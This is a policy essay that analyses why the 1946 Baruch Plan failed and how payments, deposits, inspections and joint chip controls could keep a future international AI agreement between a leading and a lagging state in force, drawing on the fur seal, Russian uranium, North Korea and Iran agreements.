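The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published in March 1946. The report is named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, whose committee asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who led the five consultants who wrote it. Another of the consultants was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war.

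If countries run their own uranium mines and reactors, an inspector has to work out what each one is for. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, avoided this problem by proposing an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and every plant able to make material for bombs. A national uranium mine would then be illegal whatever its purpose. Countries could still run research reactors, use radioactive tracers and generate power from "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that no such treatment is technically possible, so sharing this fuel would have been riskier than Barnard and colleagues believed.

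The Authority would also build plants in other countries until there was a "strategic balance" among them. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the host country's army. They relied on other countries having similar plants, so that a state that seized one would gain no lasting advantage. In effect, each country would have kept an equal threat to resume racing. This form of power-sharing was probably worth more to the Soviet Union than reactors and tracers, but it would not have come until the plants were built.

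### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch kept the Authority but wanted to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies. His most important change was to add penalties for any country that broke the rules. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto these penalties.

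According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for a US House of Representatives committee, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed this. They saw their scheme as a warning device. A country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and the others could use that year to respond. Baruch thought a warning was too weak, and Truman backed him.

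The United States had wanted a veto in the UN Charter in 1945 because it would not let an international body send American forces into action without its consent. A year later, it asked the Soviet Union to give up that protection on atomic matters. This demand made the bargain worse for the Soviet Union, the laggard, and probably gave the United States little extra security, since the only real way to punish a great power was war, and a voting rule could neither start nor prevent one.

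### Who had to give what, and when

The consultants had not planned to set out stages. According to Wu, they reluctantly added a section on them because Acheson's committee insisted, though they worried it would suggest distrust of other nations. The main strategic reason for stages came from Vannevar Bush, a science adviser on the committee, who argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger, because it was keeping large armies while the United States sent its soldiers home.

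The report and Baruch's speech together give roughly this order:

| Stage | What the Soviet Union gives | What the United States gives |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Its participation | Enough theory for other delegations to judge the plan |
| The Authority begins work | A full survey of its uranium and thorium, and control over them | The same for its own deposits, and most of its remaining scientific knowledge |
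| The Authority takes over production | Any plants of its own, and the right to build more | Its production plants and the knowledge of how to run them |
| Controls and punishments are fully working | Nothing further | An end to bomb-making, disposal of existing bombs, and knowledge of how to build them |

The early American disclosures had some value, since Acheson's committee estimated that the first of them could save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The survey also applied to everyone, including the United States, which was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium.

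Even so, the two sides would have been in very different positions if the process had stopped halfway. The Soviet Union would have permanently given away the locations of its uranium and atomic sites, while the United States would still have had its bombs, plants and trained people. Barnard and colleagues presented this as a strength of their plan, assuring American readers that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, looked at it from the Soviet side. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

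Baruch left the stages, and how one would lead to the next, to be set out in the Authority's charter. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, the twelve-member body he was addressing, later proposed that it should decide when each stage was complete. Nine of the other eleven members voted with the United States that December, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any close decision. It was also unclear whether the Commission would decide the most important step, which was when the United States would stop making bombs. In his letter introducing the report, Acheson wrote that the American government would have to make that choice in the light of "all the facts of the world situation". Zaidi and Dafoe call this kind of advantage a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process partway and lose very little.

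### The Soviet offer and the vote

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised the proposal in a telegram that month as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, together with the destruction of existing ones. The United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

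Destroying the bombs first would have put the United States at risk, much as Baruch's order of steps did the Soviet Union. Once the American bombs were gone, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to accept inspectors, and its own delegates conceded that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control. That July, Truman had told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

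The two sides disagreed even about what the United States would give up. A Soviet amendment on destroying weapons did not say what would happen to the nuclear fuel inside them. The American delegate objected that the fuel was the real danger, since anyone who had it could make new bombs. His objection was reasonable, but it also weakened the American promise, because a country that scrapped its bombs but kept the fuel and the knowledge could rearm faster than any other.

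At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote in effect ended it. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

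### Did the order of steps sink the plan?

The negotiating record gives the claim a good deal of support. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Two and a half years later, in November 1948, a draft directive to Soviet negotiators contained much the same complaint, that quotas for atomic production were of no use without a ban on the weapons first, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

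The complaint was also reasonable, because the Soviet Union could end the American monopoly without American help. Suppose that ending it was worth 1 to Stalin if it happened at once, and 10% less for each year of delay. The Soviet programme ended it about three years after Baruch's speech. If Stalin thought in 1946 that the programme had an 80% chance of succeeding in that time, it was worth 0.58 to him. A plan certain to end the monopoly after five years would have been worth 0.59, about the same. If he gave the Americans only a 50% chance of keeping their promise, the plan was worth 0.30, and the promised benefit would have had to be nearly twice as large to match the programme.

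Even if the Americans had promised to disarm within a year, Stalin would still have needed to think it 65% likely that they would. These figures are invented. They leave out the cost of a bomb programme and the danger of an arms race, which favour the plan, as well as the loss of secrecy and the value of having a bomb, which favour the programme. But they suggest that a deferred benefit has to be credible as well as large, and that the surest way to make it credible is to deliver it first. Gromyko asked the United States to do this, but it thought it could not do so safely.

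Peaceful atomic energy could make an acceptable bargain more attractive, but it was unlikely to compensate a government for giving up a weapon that it expected its main rival to keep for years. Nobody knew in 1946 what atomic energy would be worth, and most of the benefit would have come after the controls.

The United States might have been able to make a smaller concession early on. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. It could have offered to stop making bombs the day the survey of Soviet uranium began, while keeping the ones it had. Those would have provided some deterrent against the Soviet armies that worried Bush, and the Authority could have verified the halt at a handful of known plants. Acheson had deliberately left this choice open in his letter. But the United States never went further than pledging to act once the safeguards were effective, so it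 is unknown how Moscow would have answered a better-timed offer.

### Rival explanations, and what a better payment could have done

The most serious rival explanation is that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables from late 1946 to show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but cautions that this does not mean Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin also wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its nuclear monopoly, which he could do by criticising the plan and offering an alternative that sounded reasonable.

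Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that belief was part of Stalin's reason, scrapping American bombs in front of Soviet witnesses might have weakened it. That probably would not have been enough, because American engineers would still have known how to build more, and a cautious dictator would have wanted the same ability. A larger payment of another kind, such as reactors or money, would have done even less, because it would not have reduced his fear of a rival with the bomb.

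The Soviet refusal of inspection is harder to separate from the order of steps. Stalin disliked having foreigners on Soviet territory, and openness might have threatened his regime and shown American bombers where to strike. An attack was a real concern, since several American generals favoured a preventive war while only the United States had the bomb. No payment could easily compensate a state for making itself easier to attack, but inspection would have been much less dangerous if the United States had given up its bombs first.

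The cables show some Soviet movement on inspection. After the Americans attacked the Soviet position for saying nothing about control, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested on 7 November 1946 that the Soviet Union propose permanent international control with its own inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, but Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits and opposed stationing inspectors permanently in a country. The majority on the Commission also complained that the Soviet proposals almost ignored secret plants, which the United States most wanted to find. If the United States had provided benefits earlier, the Soviet Union might have allowed more openness, but perhaps not enough to satisfy Washington.

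Domestic politics limited what the United States could offer. The senators whom Baruch briefed two days before his speech seemed to welcome his version of the plan, and it is hard to imagine them welcoming one that scrapped the bombs first. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's judgment, the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. To make Moscow a better offer, it would therefore have needed a Soviet concession that American politicians valued. The obvious one was a cut in the Soviet armies, which were the reason Bush wanted to keep the bomb. The United Nations was discussing general arms reductions that autumn, and Molotov's proposals covered both these and atomic weapons, but no such trade followed.

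Finally, US-Soviet relations were breaking down over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In principle, Washington could have offered concessions there in return for Soviet agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that international control might have succeeded in very different circumstances, including less conflict over Europe and Asia. But much of the harm from such concessions would have fallen on Poles and Romanians, and each concession might have convinced American critics that Stalin would ask for more.

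Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail, and the evidence fits that view. The plan could have failed even with a less suspicious government in Moscow, because its order of steps required the weaker side to rely on a promise with no date. A better order would probably not have saved it while Stalin was in power.

### How writers on AI use the case

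Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers mainly treat the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning. She also found a more hopeful use of the plan. Governments once seriously discussed putting a dangerous technology under international ownership, so proposals to do the same with AI look less outlandish. A 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, for example, revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

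Zaidi and Dafoe argue similarly, and at greater length, that radical proposals can win support even from people who think mainly in terms of national power, but that this support can be thin and cynical. Baruch's team backed international control only as long as the United States did not have to compromise much. A government in state A's position might likewise sign a triggered agreement because it expects that the other side will refuse or that the trigger will never be met.

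*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, argues, in Hatz's summary, that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that an AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to its rivals. The offer did look that way from Moscow, although on paper the plan would have ended the American advantage. It looked like a lock-in because the advantage would last throughout the transition and American engineers would keep their experience afterwards. A fair final arrangement may therefore do little to reassure B if A stays in control for years before it takes effect.

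Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. They doubt the major powers will agree on AI until they reach a similar shared understanding of stability. This view fits the earlier calculation, in which two equal rivals needed no side payment, but it is discouraging for a triggered agreement, which has to work when the rivals are becoming less equal.

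The case also comes up in the debate about pausing AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than an agency with narrower powers, such as the IAEA, created in 1957. A narrower agency requires each country to give up less, so a smaller payment might persuade it to join. But such an agency also controls less, and the IAEA did not stop the nuclear powers' arms race.

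### Signing before the weapon exists

The largest difference between the Baruch Plan and a triggered AI agreement is timing. In 1946 the United States already had the weapon, and everybody knew which side would have to give it up. States would sign a triggered agreement before anyone had the decisive capability, while both A and B still had some reason to want fair terms for whoever comes second.

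The early steps could also be more equal. The survey of Soviet uranium was threatening because the United States already had bombs to drop on the sites it found. If A and B declared their AI chips to each other years before the trigger, each would reveal the same kind of information, and neither could yet use it to win outright. They could find out whether inspection works while a breakdown would still do fairly little harm. Baruch's sequence, with openness first and the leader's sacrifice later, might then be tolerable.

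This advantage fades once the trigger is met. A then has something like the American monopoly of 1946, at least for a while, and the treaty requires it to stop. A can argue, as Truman did, that it should keep its lead until it is certain that nobody can secretly catch up. If the treaty lets A decide when that is, B is in the same position as the Soviet Union was. An agreement signed early can settle who decides before anyone knows whom the answer will favour, for example by naming a neutral body to confirm each step. The next section covers other ways to secure a deferred promise.

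B would also have more to bargain with than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union had no bomb when Baruch made his offer, and many American officials thought it would need a decade or more to build one. If B is six months behind in AI, it already has capable models and trained researchers, and can resume racing soon after A breaks a promise.

The promised benefit would be harder to define for AI, however. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and having even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. One Soviet test was enough to end the American monopoly. AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues. If A promised to hand over its current best model in five years and kept that promise, B might still be five years behind.

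Inspectors could have watched the United States dismantle a bomb and weighed the fuel from it, but if A promised to delete a dangerous model, B could watch it erase one copy and never know whether there was another. The American government also owned its bombs and could have handed them over itself, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models. A's government would first have to take control of the models it had promised to give up, and the companies would have good reason to resist.

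## Making payments that continue after the trigger fires

Any payment in a triggered agreement raises the problem of whether B pays first or A complies first. Suppose B pays A before the trigger fires. With the earlier values (U = 2, p = 0.1) and A's chance of winning at 0.8, A expects 1.44 from racing and 1 from complying. If B pays 0.5 in advance, A expects 1.94 from racing and 1.5 from complying. A keeps the money either way, so the payment gives it no added reason to stay in the agreement.

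Paying afterwards has the opposite problem, because the payer can refuse to pay. In a shared lead, A can withhold B's share once A has won, and in a paid halt, B can withhold A's payment once A has lost its lead.

A payment therefore has to arrive while the recipient can still lose something by cheating and the payer can still lose something by not paying. The order of steps in the Baruch Plan did not meet this condition, because the Soviet Union would have opened its territory years before the United States gave up its bombs.

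### Instalments and indexing

The simplest remedy is to divide both sides' obligations into small steps. A halts for a month, inspectors confirm it, B pays for that month, and they start again. If either side stops, the other loses about a month of payment or development time.

Instalments limit B's losses, but A will stay only while the remaining payments are worth at least what it would gain by leaving. Suppose that gain stays at 0.44, and B promises 0.5 in ten equal payments. After two payments only 0.4 remains, so A leaves. B could avoid this by paying for as long as the halt lasts. If A values a payment next year at 95% of the same payment now, about 0.023 a year is enough, because the value of the remaining payments never shrinks. Alternatively, A could give up part of its ability to race with each payment, for example by destroying a tenth of its chips. If its gain from leaving shrinks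 at the same rate as the remaining payments, A always has a reason to stay.

This assumes that inspectors can catch a violation before it becomes decisive, which is harder after the trigger. If A's research runs three times faster, A can make what used to be nine months of progress in the three months between inspections. Inspectors would have to come monthly instead of quarterly to keep the risk the same.

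A's gain from defecting also grows with its lead, so the parties could index the payment, using a formula that raises or lowers it as the lead changes. With the earlier values, the smallest payment A will accept rises by 0.018 for each percentage point added to its chance of winning. Nobody can observe that chance, so the formula would have to use something both sides can check, such as the number of chips A runs or the share of research its AI does. If the formula aims for the middle of the range of payments both sides would accept, its estimate of A's chance can be off by about 5.5 percentage points in either direction before one side would rather race. The two governments would probably disagree about A's chance by more than that.

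### Deposits and hostages

B could also deposit the money with a third party, which pays A as inspectors confirm each step. A then doesn't depend on B's goodwill, and B gets the balance back if A cheats. The United States and Iran ended the Tehran hostage crisis this way in January 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England, and Iran received its part only after Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran.

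The third party has to be able to resist pressure from both sides. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue went from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, where Iran could spend it on humanitarian goods. Iran released the prisoners it held. A few weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar agreed to keep Iran from using the money.

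A could also make a deposit that it would forfeit by defecting. At P = 0.8, a deposit of 0.44 would keep A in the agreement without any payment from B, provided A was certain it would lose the deposit if it defected. If A thought it had an even chance of getting the deposit back, the deposit would have to be 0.88.

Deposits make an early agreement much cheaper than a late one. A state with a 60% chance of winning needs a payment of only 0.08 to sign, because the 60% already averages over futures in which its lead grows or shrinks. If it makes a large enough deposit at signing, it will stay even if its chance later rises to 80%, at which point a state that had made no deposit would want 0.44.

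A could place some assets, such as data centres, in B's territory, where B could seize them if A defected. Unlike money, the chips would also help B in the race that followed, lowering A's chance of winning. But A might be able to disable the chips remotely, and B might seize them without cause. Chips also lose much of their value within a few years, so A would have to keep sending new ones to a rival.

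### The fur seal convention of 1911

Four countries used several of these remedies to protect North Pacific fur seals. Most of the seals bred on American and Russian islands, where hunters could select surplus young males. Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals at sea, killing many females whose pups then starved on land. The United States could not legally stop them, because a tribunal in Paris had ruled in 1893 that American jurisdiction did not extend to the high seas.

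Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States and Russia gave Canada and Japan a share of their sealskins in return for giving up hunting at sea. Each gave 15% of the skins taken on its islands every year to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a small herd of its own, gave 10% of the skins from that herd to each of the other three countries. All four banned commercial hunting at sea, allowed each other's patrols to seize offending ships, and refused to import skins without an official mark.

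A deal to protect the North Pacific seal herd had to include every country whose hunting could ruin it. Between 30 and 50 Japanese ships hunted in the Bering Sea each year, according to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an editorial published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1911. An agreement between the United States and Britain, which negotiated for Canada, would therefore have been worthless without Japan. The treaty they signed in February 1911 would take effect only if Japan and Russia also agreed to stop hunting the seals.

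A percentage is worth nothing if the payer stops producing, and the United States insisted on its right to suspend the killing on its islands. The editorial pointed out that Canada could then have given up sealing at sea and received no compensation. The convention dealt with this by setting a minimum:

- The United States advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, and could recover the money only from their later shares of skins.
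- It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins in any year when it allowed commercial killing.
- It owed each of them $10,000 for any year when it did not, unless the herd fell below 100,000.

Russia and Japan accepted a different safeguard. After the first five years, they generally had to kill at least 5% of their seals each year, so that there would be something to share.

The minimum mattered almost immediately. In 1912 Congress banned commercial sealing for five years, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*. Canada and Japan had already received their advances, and they continued to refrain from hunting seals at sea.

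According to Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*, the herd had roughly doubled by 1916. The number of pups born each year on the main American islands rose from about 82,000 in 1912 to about 530,000 by 1940. As the herd grew, a crew could have made more profit by hunting at sea, but the value of a 15% share rose too, so nobody had to recalculate the percentage.

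Japan gave notice in October 1940, saying that the seals had recovered and were now damaging its fisheries, and the convention ended a year later. It had lasted thirty years, which is a long time for such a bargain, though fur was never important enough for any of the four governments to risk much over it.

### Twenty years of Russian uranium

In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested that the United States buy the uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads, and the US and Russian governments signed an agreement in 1993. Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel over twenty years and expected to earn about $12 billion. *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the payments worked in the early years.

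The American buyer, USEC, was government-owned until 1998 and private afterwards. It paid for the enrichment, about two thirds of the fuel's value, within 60 days of each delivery. These payments came to $381 million in 1999. Neither side had to trust the other with much at any time. If the deliveries had been evenly spread, USEC would have owed Russia at most about $63 million at once, or half of one per cent of what Russia expected from the whole agreement.

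Deliveries stopped or fell behind five times between 1995 and 2000, and GAO traces three of the interruptions to the natural uranium, which made up the remaining third of the value. Under a 1996 law, Russia had to sell this uranium on the world market. Prices were falling and import restrictions kept Russia out of much of the American and European markets, so it earned less than it had expected and held back deliveries. The payment depended on the price of uranium, which had little to do with how much money Russia needed to keep participating. AI payments could fail in the same way if they were tied to, say, the share prices of AI companies.

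Outsiders could also interrupt the deal. In 2000 a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government threatened to seize the payments through American courts, and Russia halted shipments until President Bill Clinton issued an order protecting the money. A year earlier, USEC had considered giving up its role unless the US government paid it $200 million. USEC carried on without the money, but the government had no plan for replacing the company.

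The agreement survived all this, as well as the wars in Kosovo and Georgia. USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013) announced the last delivery that December. Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz put Russia's total revenue at about $17 billion. The Russian seller estimated $13 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*.

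Inspection was useful but incomplete. *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2013) notes that the agreement let each government monitor the other's part of the work. American experts visited one of the Russian plants about 94 times, but in 2000 American officials still had no access to the places where Russia took its warheads apart. They could manage without that access because they were paying for fuel, which they could weigh and test on arrival. In a paid halt, B would be paying for training runs not to happen, so it would have no delivery to check.

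Russia was also selling material it no longer needed, and it kept thousands of warheads. The purchase shows that two former enemies can spend two decades exchanging money for disarmament, but it is much weaker evidence that money can get a state to give up an advantage it still wants.

### North Korea's reactors and Iran's sanctions relief

North Korea valued the plutonium programme it was giving up. Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, it froze the programme at Yongbyon and let international inspectors monitor the site. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors, with a target completion date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The reactors were expected to cost about $4.6 billion, and South Korea and Japan were to pay most of it.

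The oil came in instalments. Deliveries were often late because Congress had to approve the money each year and many members disliked the agreement, but the freeze held for eight years. The reactors were a single large reward at the end. North Korea would receive their main nuclear components only after it had satisfied inspectors about its past plutonium production, and it would dismantle its old plants only as the new reactors were completed. Work ran years behind schedule, and builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete foundation until August 2002.

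Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium at sites the Yongbyon inspectors were not watching. Oil shipments stopped after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and soon restarted its old reactor. It had already lost the oil, and none of the new reactors it had been promised was working, so it could not lose those by leaving. The two governments still disagree about who broke the agreement first, but both had kept the means to leave. North Korea still had its old plants and about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium, and the United States had not handed over anything that would run without American support.

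The Iran deal of 2015 tied benefits more closely to completed steps. Before it received most of the sanctions relief, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016. Iran then regained access to frozen assets and could sell oil freely again. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use about $50 billion of those assets.

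The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had prepared carefully for Iranian cheating, but much less well for an American departure. If Iran cheated, any of the major powers in the deal could bring back United Nations sanctions, and no other country could veto this. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, and the United States restored its sanctions that year. Those sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments wanted to keep the deal and set up a special payment channel, but most of their companies preferred the American market.

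Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67%. Sending its old stock to Russia had delayed Iran, but it still had centrifuges and people who knew how to use them. It kept the assets it had recovered before 2018, but the oil sales, which were supposed to give it a lasting reason to comply, depended on one government's decision.

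### Why two of them lasted

The timing of the exchange explains part of the difference. Skins changed hands at the end of each season, and money followed each uranium delivery within weeks. Oil deliveries to North Korea came close to this pattern, and that part of the agreement lasted eight years. The reactors it was promised did not fit the pattern, and neither did Iran's bargain, in which Iran completed large physical steps in return for relief that had to continue for years.

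In the two agreements that lasted, the restraint also generated the payment. Seals spared at sea could be harvested for their skins on land, and uranium that Russia removed from weapons became fuel that American power stations bought. Nobody had to persuade a legislature every year to spend money on a rival. North Korea's freeze, by contrast, did not generate the oil used to pay for it, and Iran's restraint generated no income for the United States.

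The payer's own loss from stopping may be the best single guide to whether payments will continue. By 2000 Russian material made up almost 40% of American sales of nuclear fuel, so the United States could not have stopped buying it without hurting its own power companies. If the United States had withheld seal skins from Canada and Japan, their ships could have resumed hunting seals at sea the following season. By contrast, it saved money by cancelling North Korea's oil and lost fairly little by restoring sanctions on Iran.

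Four agreements are too few to prove this. The two that failed were also the ones between open enemies, about weapons that one side still wanted, so they would have been harder to sustain under any terms. But the payment terms help explain how they failed, in particular why Iran had no remedy when the United States left.

A paid halt in AI looks more like the failures, because its benefit can't be divided. It would make a catastrophe less likely, which may be worth more than any seal harvest, but no one can hand over 15% of that reduction in risk. A shared lead has something to divide, because A's research continues and B's restraint makes that research safer. If A also depended on B for minerals or chip-making materials, A would immediately lose something by withholding B's share.

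### Several states' signatures on every chip

Joint control over chips would let B impose a loss on A regardless of what the two countries traded. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each AI chip has a secure processor that enforces a set of rules, such as a limit on training runs. The processor accepts new rules only if every state in a small group has signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months. If no new set replaces it, the chip shuts down or allows only small computations.

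If A stopped delivering B's share, B could refuse to sign. A's chips would then stop working within three months, and A could not fix this by passing a law or electing a new president. Aarne and Petrie mention that states might use the power to refuse to obtain an "equitable distribution of benefits" or stricter safety rules.

The same chips could make the share harder to take back. A could send B a model that runs only on approved chips in B's own data centres. B could use it in private, A could not withdraw it, and the chips would stop B from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. This would give B more than access to the model over the internet but less than the weights themselves. The model would still become outdated, so B would want each new one as it appeared. The chips might also block A from running a new model until B had received it, although Aarne and Petrie think this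 would be difficult to build without a trusted third party.

The objection is that B can refuse to sign even when A has delivered everything it promised. Suppose A would lose 0.3 from a shutdown and B would lose 0.1. B could then demand almost 0.3 for its signature. A would get about 0.7 from the agreement instead of 1, which would give it more reason to build chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie worry especially about a state that has secretly learned to bypass its own locks. Such a state could refuse every update and switch off its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

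One proposal is to let some of the states extend the old rules when the group can't agree on new ones. This reduces the scope for extortion, but it also weakens the laggard. If one signature is enough for an extension, the leader (A) can extend the rules even if the laggard (B) refuses. If any two of three states can extend them, B can stop A only when the third state agrees with B, and those two could also work together to extort A.

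Narrowing B's power to withhold updates might be safer. Chips that serve hospitals and businesses could fall back on permanent rules that allow their usual work but not AI research, so B's refusal to sign an update would stop only the research. B could also sign several updates in advance and leave them with a neutral body, which would release each one after confirming that B's share had arrived. B could not then withhold those updates if A had delivered the share. The neutral body would need to be as independent as the holder of a deposit, and both sides would have to accept the updates months ahead.

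The locks that give B leverage over payments also create another risk for the agreement. A state that discovers cheating may need months to unlock its own chips while the cheater pulls ahead, whereas with inspections alone it could start racing at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as inspectors could detect cheating quickly. If a successful bypass raised the cheater's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the payment needed to deter it would rise from 0.08 to 0.44.

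### When nobody can enforce the promise

All these remedies work only if others can still hurt A. Sufficiently advanced AI might give A new weapons, an economy that needs no imports and a defence against nuclear attack. A could then seize a deposit, recover its data centres by force and replace its locked chips with new ones. Nobody could enforce A's earlier promises, even those in treaties or contracts. A might keep them anyway, but B would be relying on A's character.

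This affects the bargain long before A reaches that position. If B expects it, B will treat any share due afterwards as almost worthless and may refuse a deal that both sides would like. B may also stop cooperating while it still has some power, much as a cash payment arrangement breaks down early when both sides know which payment will be the last.

A paid halt is less exposed than a shared lead because, if the halt works, A never gains overwhelming power and B can go on paying for decades. A could still gain that power in secret, so the controls must be working before A is able to try. In a shared lead, A is supposed to keep advancing, so B must either receive what it most needs before A gets too far ahead or keep a physical means of stopping A's research.

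For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie expect laggards to bargain early. A leader would prefer to promise only that it will respect other states' sovereignty, for example by not building defences that make their nuclear weapons useless. But a laggard that accepts this promise may be too far behind to negotiate when an unforeseen threat appears. It does better to ask for limits on the lead itself while its army and economy still give it bargaining power.

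### What has to be ready before the trigger

Paying A everything early would bring back the original problem, because A would have the money whatever it did. The answer is to set up the controls and set aside the money early, but release it gradually.

| Arrangement | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | Inspectors have access and have completed some trial rounds | Payments follow each confirmed step |
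| Indexing | The parties have agreed on the measure, the formula and a minimum | The formula adjusts the payment |
| Deposits | The money is with a third party that neither side can pressure | The third party releases or forfeits it |
| Assets in the other's territory | The data centres are running there | The owner replaces old chips |
| Joint control | Most AI chips have the lock | States renew their signatures every few months |
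| B's share in a shared lead | B has models running on its own chips, and reserves of its own | B receives new models while it can still stop A |

Governments are reluctant to commit large sums early, so the treaty could require smaller deposits at first and raise them as AI takes over more of the research. The increases might come at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to the trigger. Each increase would test whether the leader still intended to comply. If the leader refused one, the other states would find out while they could still respond.

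Replacing chips takes years, while money can be transferred in a day. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, a lock built into every new chip from today would cover about seven eighths of that power after three years. The remaining eighth would equal all the computing power that exists today. Engineers would first have to design a lock that rival governments trusted, and the trigger could easily come before this work was finished. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely at first on inspections and deposits, with joint control added later if there was time.
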